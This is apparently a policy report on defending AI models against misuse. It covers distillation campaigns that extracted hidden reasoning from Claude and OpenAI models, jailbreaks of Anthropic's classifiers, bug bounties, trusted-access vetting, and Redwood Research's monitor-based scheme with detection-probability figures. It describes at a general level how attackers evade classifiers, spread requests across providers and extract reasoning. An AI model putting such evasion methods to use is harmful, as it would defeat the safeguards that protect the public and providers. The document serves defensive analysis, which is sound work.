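The best-documented case of sharing between rivals concerns distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but distillation is illicit when the teacher's provider forbids it. Companies that copy a model without permission especially want its reasoning, the steps it writes before it answers, because a student learns more from how the teacher solved a problem than from the solution alone. Providers usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary.

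AI developers find it hard to cooperate against illicit distillation because the evidence consists largely of customers' accounts and requests, which companies are especially reluctant to show competitors. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, sorts this evidence into four kinds: what users ask for, who they appear to be, where their traffic comes from and how their behaviour changes over time. When someone copying a model spreads their requests across its developer and several cloud companies, privacy rules and other legal limits restrict how much of this evidence the companies can exchange while the copying continues.

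The methods used to copy a model also have innocent uses. A student may ask a model to explain its steps, and a software company may use a model to grade another model's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this overlap as a significant obstacle to detection.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company identified Moonshot partly by matching technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

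Six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American rivals had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such copying. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The copying continued. In September 2026, Anthropic named seven China-based developers that had targeted Claude since February, and gave figures for five of them.

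| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | at least 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | at least 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

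The other two worked less directly. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

Anthropic reports that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that identifies one of these networks and shares what it finds may therefore help other providers defend against several companies trying to copy their models.

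Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A provider that improves its own defences can therefore lead a copier to switch to a competitor's model, and warning the competitor won't help much if its safeguards can't stop the copier.

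In a joint advisory of September 2026 on copying by Chinese AI companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also warn that the copiers deliberately spread their work over several providers so that no provider sees all of it. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud companies and the services that route requests to many models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet, arguing that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique.

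On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into revealing it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

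OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no evidence and was unsure whether all of it was connected. OpenAI fixed the flaw and told the Forum about the incident because models from other companies had the same weakness. Anthropic had caught Moonshot and DeepSeek exploiting much the same weakness in Claude that summer.

Two Forum members were therefore facing a similar attack at about the same time, which is when exchanging warnings should help most. The number of suspicious users on OpenAI's service almost quadrupled in about three days, so a warning would have had to arrive within days to make much difference. The Forum has not published a record of who warned whom and when, so it is impossible to tell whether the agreement shortened either campaign.

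### Protecting the public or protecting the firms

This cooperation could protect the public because a student model can learn its teacher's skills without its refusals, and can then be used without the provider's classifiers and investigators. Anthropic's research found that distilling one of the most advanced models can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if the copied conversations contain little about either subject. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's tests, students trained on a model's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than students trained on summaries of it.

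It is much harder to say how far copying has advanced the Chinese models. CNAS cites estimates that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, while DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion for one stage of training its R1 model. Even a third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. The amount of text is also not a measure of how much a model learned from it. CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied material, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has.

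Customers of the Chinese companies also had reason to want the practice stopped. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another had exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Both presumably thought their data was staying with the company whose model they had chosen.

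But the companies that share this information also want to stop competitors from selling similar models for less. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that a distillation announcement also stressed the case for American limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back the same competitors. Making copying harder may hurt people who use cheap or free Chinese models. It may also hurt the providers' own customers, since hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for them to notice when an agent is going wrong. O'Shei raises this objection but also reports that OpenAI cut the success rate of one kind of extraction attempt from 54.0% to 0.2% between two versions of Astra.

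Cooperation against distillation seems to protect mainly the firms, and nobody has measured how much it protects the public. It is weak evidence that the same companies would cooperate as well against a danger that did not cost them money. The dating-app case is better evidence, because Anthropic had little to gain commercially from telling its rivals about it.

### Other channels and proposals

Direct contact between two companies remains important for sharing anything outside the Forum's rules. It can be fast, and the sender can choose a recipient that needs the information. However, it depends on people knowing whom to contact, and a small developer without a threat intelligence team may never receive the information.

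The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would be open to many more organisations. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chip company NVIDIA, announced the plan on 4 August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, notify any organisation affected, and analyse the causes together without assigning blame. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules for anyone to use. It would treat open and proprietary systems alike, and no single company could control its findings.

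Reports of near misses may be the most valuable information to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other organisations with similar systems need to know about it. NVIDIA presented SAFE mainly as a response to incidents involving AI agents, so deliberate misuse by people would be only part of its work. SAFE was still a draft when the alliance announced it and invited others to help write the rules.

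Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter about AI-enabled hacking. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks security companies to share threat intelligence and tested plans, and governments to strengthen the channels for exchanging such intelligence with industry. It asks developers of advanced AI to give their threat assessments to governments, security partners and the people who maintain open-source software. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the signatories committed to no deadlines or investments. The letter is therefore not yet evidence of anything these companies have done.

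Some researchers want the government to take part directly. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a centre where officials and AI companies would combine what they know about threats. Providers can see what people ask their models, while intelligence agencies may know which states or groups are trying to acquire a dangerous ability. Much of this intelligence is classified, so a provider may not recognise the most worrying requests. Hersman thinks the gap is worst in biology, which has no equivalent of the existing channels for sharing information about hacking threats.

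Hersman's main example is a dispute in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for over two weeks. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the jailbreak that prompted it was narrow. She says the two sides had no shared set of facts and improvised the procedure. Three research organisations, including CNAS, have also called for closer exchange between government and AI companies.

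The same dispute shows why such a centre would be difficult to set up. Companies share less when they fear the recipient will use the information against them, and this recipient had just taken two of Anthropic's models off the market. A centre would need rules on whether officials could use a voluntary warning as grounds for a ban. It would also need rules on users' conversations, since customers gave them to a company and not to an intelligence agency.

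### What the arrangement leaves out

The Forum's agreement is the most developed of these channels, but it is voluntary. A member can withhold a warning that would embarrass it or help a competitor, and can benefit from other members' warnings while sending few of its own.

The membership is also small. The American agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies have copied, but its developer, xAI, is not one of the six firms in the agreement. In the four-provider example, if the last provider is outside the scheme and takes the full 30 days, the ring's access rises from 45 days to 70, and if that provider never looks for misuse, the ring keeps its access indefinitely.

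Many developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are also outside the Forum. Its members have an obvious reason not to send confidential details of their safeguards to companies that several of them accuse of copying. But these companies also run their own services, and someone banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can switch to them. When Claude's classifiers interfered with the virology platform, the platform's developer routed biology requests to more permissive models. If someone has downloaded a model, no provider can act on a warning about them.

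The Forum could answer some of these doubts, without revealing anything an attacker could use, by publishing how many warnings members sent in a year, how long they usually took to arrive, and how often the recipient found related activity on its own service. The August letter proposes similar measures for security companies, including how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. At least four of the Forum's six members are connected with that letter or its signatories, so they would find it hard to object to the principle of publishing such figures.

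## How are safeguards revised after misuse is found?

A warning from another developer is useful only if the provider that receives it can act on it. The provider can close an account in minutes, but to stop other people from using the same method through different accounts, it has to change the safeguard.

### The revision cycle

Suppose an investigator finds that a ring selling fake investments has written hundreds of messages that the provider's scam classifier scored as harmless. The provider then goes through a cycle of revising its safeguards. The timings given here are approximate because providers rarely publish them.

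1. Someone finds the problem. It may be an investigator, a paid tester, a customer or another developer, and it can take anything from hours to many months.
2. Staff describe the pattern, such as a promise of guaranteed returns followed by a deadline, and judge how serious it is. This takes hours or days.
3. A language model writes thousands of similar messages in a few hours. It also writes harmless ones that look alike, such as a bank's warnings about investment scams.
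4. Engineers retrain the classifier on the old and new examples, which takes hours or days. Changing what the main model refuses can take months if they wait for its next version.
5. They test for new errors over days or weeks. The classifier has to catch the new scam, still catch the old ones and not flag many more honest users. Engineers can run it silently on real traffic, where it scores requests but blocks nothing.
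6. The provider releases the new classifier, often within hours, because the model runs on computers it controls.
7. Investigators watch for what the ring does next, and the cycle starts again.

Providers can also use stopgaps while the slower steps are under way, such as blocking the exact wording of the ring's script.

Steps that need human judgement often take longer than the computing. Anthropic spent several weeks on one revision of the biology classifier for its Fable 5 model. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

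### Learning from a handful of attacks

Attackers have publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore suggested in *Rapid Response* that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, detect them quickly, and use the first few to block similar ones.

The researchers tested this with six known families of jailbreak and three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. They gave the defence a few successful attacks from each family. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per family, each in the same style but with a different harmful goal. Of the five ways they tried using these examples, retraining a classifier that checks requests before they reach the model worked best.

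After the classifier was retrained using one real example from each attack family, the success rate of new attacks from the same families fell by 99.6%, and that of altered versions not used in training fell by 93.6%. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks succeeded on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 imitations. Filters that matched fixed text patterns also worked well against close copies, but against altered versions they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did. All five methods made the models refuse somewhat more harmless requests, though the retrained classifier added very few refusals.

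These results come from tests that favoured the defender in two ways. The researchers assumed that a provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is often the hardest part. They also chose the altered versions in advance, whereas real attackers would study the new classifier for weaknesses. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does limited harm, because the provider can repair the safeguard before much damage accumulates. It would be a poor main defence if a single reply could cause a disaster.

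Later work suggests that such fixes work well against close relatives of a known attack but can't be relied on against an attack based on a new idea. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to resist attacks that had already succeeded did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Separate classifiers that learned from a written description of the harmful subject as well as from known attacks did better, blocking over 95% of a set of automated attacks that used methods missing from their training data. A year later, further testing found two classes of attack that such classifiers missed.

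### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example of a safeguard that has gone through several versions. They start from a "constitution", a list of what is allowed and forbidden in a subject. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

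To turn these rules into training data, engineers use a language model that has not been trained to refuse requests. The model writes requests that fall under each rule, then harmful and harmless replies. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Engineers add automatically generated attacks and ordinary requests from contractors. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for enough real misuse to learn from.

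Anthropic's testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most or all harmful questions in a subject. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps, so a method that works on only one question is much less useful to them.

| Version | Testing by people | What the tests found | Traffic refused | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
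| Prototype | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | High |
| Improved version, January 2025 | None reported in the paper | Blocked 95% of automated attacks, against 14% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | Not reported | Not reported |
| Successor, January 2026 | 1,736 hours | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | About 1% |

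The prototype was very hard to break, but it refused 44% of users' requests, too many for a commercial product. The improved version mostly fixed this. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by these classifiers, and 339 people tried. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system held for five days. Over the next two days, four people got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the demonstration measured how long a fixed safeguard lasts rather than how well a provider can repair one. The attackers also had help from an automatic grader, which showed them whether an answer was good enough.

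*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The earlier system checked requests and replies separately, while the new one checks each reply together with its request. This made it harder to fool but required 50% more computing. The researchers more than offset that increase by using a probe to screen all traffic and pass only the most suspicious 5.5% to a full classifier. The probe and the classifier also made less similar mistakes than two classifiers would have, so combining them caught more attacks.

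Much of the progress is clear, but two of the comparisons need care. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% fall in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison gives 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the fall about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less often than the final one.

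The evidence that the successor is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and if flaws turn up at random, they had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Results also depend on who does the testing. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for one intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The saving in computing is much more certain, since the final system uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation.

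### From banned accounts to new detectors

These classifiers started from a list of dangers that Anthropic had drawn up in advance. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts let the company use what attackers had done to decide what its detectors should flag.

The riskiest users in the study differed from the others in what they asked for once inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes to the techniques most closely associated with high risk scores. It is also developing signals for behaviour that the public catalogue of attack techniques doesn't cover, such as an agent that carries out many stages of an intrusion and selects its next steps without human direction. On its most capable models, Anthropic now immediately blocks some requests, including those for ransomware development and mass data theft. It directs users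 with riskier dual-use work to a programme that verifies security professionals.

This is a sensible use of the findings, but Anthropic did not report how much more misuse the revised detectors catch. Even the strongest sign of a dangerous account, moving between computers in a network, is routine for security testers hired by companies. Detectors based on banned accounts will also be best at finding similar accounts.

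### How long a flaw stays open

The exposure window is the time from the first exploitation of a flaw to a working fix. It has three parts:

Exposure window = discovery + repair + rollout

Suppose criminals start using a new jailbreak, and the provider takes 20 days to discover it, 4 to repair the classifier and 1 to deploy the new version. The window is 25 days. The table shows what happens if the provider halves one of these three times. The last column assumes that word of the jailbreak spreads and its use doubles every five days.

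| Part the provider halves | New window | Uses prevented if use is steady | Uses prevented if use doubles every five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 24.5 days | 2% | 7% |
| Repair | 23 days | 8% | 25% |
| Discovery | 15 days | 40% | 77% |

Discovering misuse a day sooner shortens the time it can continue by one day, and so does repairing the safeguard a day sooner. Discovery is the better target here because more days can be cut from it, and because cutting repair from four days to two might mean skipping the tests for new errors.

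When someone reports a flaw quickly, repair takes longer than discovery. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates for one such case. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model that day after the government restricted access to it. Anthropic announced a retrained classifier on 30 June and restored the model the next day. If the model had stayed available, the flaw would have been exposed for about 3 days before discovery and up to 18 more during repair, although the second figure includes negotiations with the government. Withdrawing the model limited the exposure to three days at most, but honest users lost access for almost three weeks.

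### Paying people to find flaws

Someone may find a flaw before any criminal has used it, and a quick repair then prevents any period of misuse. Providers encourage early discovery by paying bounties to outsiders who privately report flaws.

Anthropic tested its prototype constitutional classifiers with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, to try to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many the model answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept sending part of a reply after the classifier had flagged it. Tests of the classifier alone would not have revealed this mistake.

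Bounties have since grown. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical security flaws, which is not specifically for jailbreaks, to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

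The payment rules of a bounty affect which attacks testers look for. Sharma and colleagues point out that their testers were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for the more powerful attacks that someone planning a crime would have reason to seek.

A bounty can also bring in more reports than staff can fix at once, so providers need a way to rank them. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on:

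- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score 0 now that every security scanner detects it. Anthropic says it will immediately start fixing jailbreaks in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

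### Do fixes arrive too late?

Critics can argue that attackers adapt faster than providers, so revising safeguards after misuse leads to a long series of patches that mainly annoy honest users.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that people quickly bypassed safeguards meant to prevent the model's use in cyberattacks. Attackers have also automated their own work. A Russian group, for example, used AI to rebuild its malware.

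Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepts that probably no provider can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. The company aims to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and detect any that succeed. It keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, partly to study and fix jailbreaks. In the case that led to the withdrawal, Amazon's method had exposed several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same code. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had also examined examples from a researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5, and found that some did not come from the model and the rest contained only general, public information.

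Anthropic was judging its own product in both cases, but some outside evidence supports its assessments. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, whereas the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Such a large difference would be hard to explain if patching were futile. A successful attack can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the older classifiers to Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. They warn that this gap suggests attackers could find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

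The complaint about wrongful refusals is justified for some patches. In over 99% of cases, Fable's retrained classifier blocks the method that Amazon reported, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the method had only given access to routine defensive work. Users therefore got more wrongful refusals and very little extra safety, apparently because the government would not otherwise have let the model return.

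Other revisions have reduced refusals. The constitutional classifiers went from refusing 44% of traffic to a small fraction of 1%, and Anthropic revised Fable's biology classifier to let more legitimate work through. Hurried patches against one method seem to increase wrongful refusals, while slower revisions with better examples of harmless use can reduce them. However, the evidence for this pattern comes from a few revisions by one company, and averages over all traffic can hide a heavier burden on particular users, such as chemists. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers caused a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions.

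## What changes when access is restricted or the model can be downloaded?

A provider can repair a safeguard within days because the model stays on computers it controls. How much of that control a developer keeps depends on how it releases the model. It can admit only users it has vetted (called trusted access), open the model to anyone through its own service, or publish the files for anyone to download.

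| Safeguard | Vetted users only | Anyone, through the provider | Anyone, by download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The provider relaxes them for approved work | They work until someone finds a jailbreak | Users can train them away |
| Classifiers | The provider loosens them for approved work | They can check all traffic | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The provider knows which customer sent a request | The provider sees requests, but often not who is behind them | The developer sees nothing |
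| Bans | A banned user has to pass vetting again | A banned user can open a new account | They don't affect existing copies |
| Revision | It reaches every user at once | It reaches every user at once | It reaches only people who download the new version |

Some companies run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access to them. They can monitor and ban customers like any other provider, but a banned customer can switch to another company or run the model themselves.

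### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that excels at finding and exploiting software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later invited about 150 more. When it announced that expansion, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

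On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model answers it and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

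The classifiers sort hacking-related requests into four groups. Anthropic blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allows benign ones, such as fixing known flaws. It allows many low-risk dual-use requests but blocks a large share as a safety margin. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits or testing a client's network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this work every day, and vetting can at least partly establish who they are and whether they have permission, which a classifier can't do.

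Anthropic's safeguards for biology were broader, and at launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. One reason was a test in which Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained it for this task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the model without its biology safeguards but with its hacking safeguards still in place, so that passing one check would not remove them all.

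Because both products use the same model, someone who found a universal jailbreak for Fable would have much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Outside testers found none in over 1,000 hours before the launch, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, work in much the same way. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Most customers therefore seem to lose little by using Fable, the public version. Those affected are mainly people who work in security and biology, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directs them to verification programmes in both fields.

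### How users get vetted

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work. All three now include Mythos, with safeguards that vary by level.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
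| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team access has to show that it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. It also needs public information about its services and recent evidence of work for a client. Anthropic bans some uses at every level, including extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage.

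Several rules address weaknesses that ordinary monitoring handles poorly. Organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the Defense level will no longer accept long-lived keys. Weekly replacement would have stopped the attacker who used one customer's stolen key for about three weeks, unless the attacker could also steal the new key. Security firms need separate approval to use the model for clients. In the managed service that Anthropic permits, the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This avoids the usual problem with resellers, which is that the provider can't identify their customers.

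The vetting is still fairly light at the lowest level. A photo ID shows who someone is but not what they intend, and a skilled criminal may have a real job in security. Anthropic can compensate by monitoring vetted users closely, and it normally requires them to let it keep their data. But some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without Anthropic keeping any of their data. Until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data inside the customer's own infrastructure, it may be unable to review what some of its most trusted customers did.

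### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced the same problem with Astra. On 1 September 2026, it judged that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
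- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that no earlier OpenAI model had received this designation. The evidence included a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, in which Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In another test, led by experts, it took control of a computer that had only opened a web page file in a hardened browser.

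Two days later OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI withheld the advanced hacking functions from the public release and at first gave full access only to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

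For everyone else, much depends on refusals and classifiers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past refusals therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. For a model this capable, 8.5% still leaves a lot for the other safeguards to catch.

OpenAI's trusted access programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Blue is for defensive work, and Red is for authorised attacks and exploit development. Individuals who apply for Blue have to verify their identity and use a physical security key, which makes approved accounts harder to steal. Only organisations can apply for Red, which gives them access to specialised hacking models and fewer refusals from general ones.

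OpenAI had planned to open Astra's advanced functions to Blue users after the first testers. It has since released the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but Blue users still get Astra with standard safeguards. Many approved defenders must therefore choose between the strongest model with full restrictions and an older one with fewer. OpenAI says it is working on extending access.

### Leaks and recalls

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, even though access was restricted. One member worked for a contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

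The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. No harm is known to have followed, but the case shows a limit of vetting customers, because a developer also has to control everyone who helps build, test and run the model.

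A provider can at least withdraw a hosted model. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the order covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos for a set of US organisations, five days before the public regained access to Fable. Knowing who the users are therefore seems to make it easier to withdraw a model from only some of them, as well as to ban individuals.

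### A plan that doesn't need an unbreakable model

Trusted access resembles a proposal that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the leading models. Redwood's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* argues that a provider could prevent catastrophes even if all its models could be jailbroken. Its main example is a group of non-experts who want to build a biological weapon and need hundreds or thousands of answers from a model to get past the difficult steps.

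The provider would first remove material on subjects such as virology from its main model's training data and check that the model knew little about them. Scientists who needed this knowledge would use a separate service, running a version of the model trained on the missing material. The service would have several protections:

- Users submit a passport or similar proof of identity, which makes it hard to hold several accounts and easy to prosecute offenders.
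- The service costs perhaps five times as much as the ordinary one, which discourages unnecessary use and pays for monitoring.
- Several different AI monitors check the traffic. Some see only part of the text or a paraphrase, so that one trick is less likely to fool them all.
- Experts read the most suspicious exchanges. They ban anyone who seeks help with a weapon or tries to jailbreak the model, and they refer suspected terrorists to the police.

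The plan works because an attacker has to escape notice every time, while the provider has to catch them only once. If p is the chance of catching each harmful request and n is the number of requests the attacker needs, then:

Chance of catching the attacker = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Redwood Research supposes that experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, and that this catches each of a skilled attacker's harmful requests just 5% of the time. An attacker who needs 100 requests would still have a 99.4% chance of being caught, but that chance depends heavily on how many requests the attacker needs.

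| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Redwood Research accepts that the plan would be much weaker if people misusing a model needed only a few very good answers, and regards this as a possible crux. It thinks such answers probably matter less than long, detailed advice, but better models may need fewer exchanges to give the same help.

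The formula also assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection. If one attacker in ten had a method that evaded every monitor every time, the provider could not catch more than 90% of attackers, however many requests they made. Redwood Research responds that attackers can't experiment freely when a failed attempt gets them banned. It proposes testing the system with several teams of experts, and the system should be very likely to catch them before they complete about 50 varied requests. The test is sensible, but teams that experiment on similar open-weight models may find methods that also work on the real service.

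A large number of attackers would also be a problem. If 200 people tried, each with a 99.4% chance of being caught, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Redwood Research therefore suggests requiring the provider to shut down the service or make it much more reliable if the police have more than three open investigations into attempts to build such weapons with its models.

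### When many people need the ability

The plan suits biology, where few honest users would need the separate service. It is harder to apply to hacking, because a provider can't remove programming ability from its main model without making the model useless to many of its customers. Redwood Research accepts that a separate service would probably not work for hacking.

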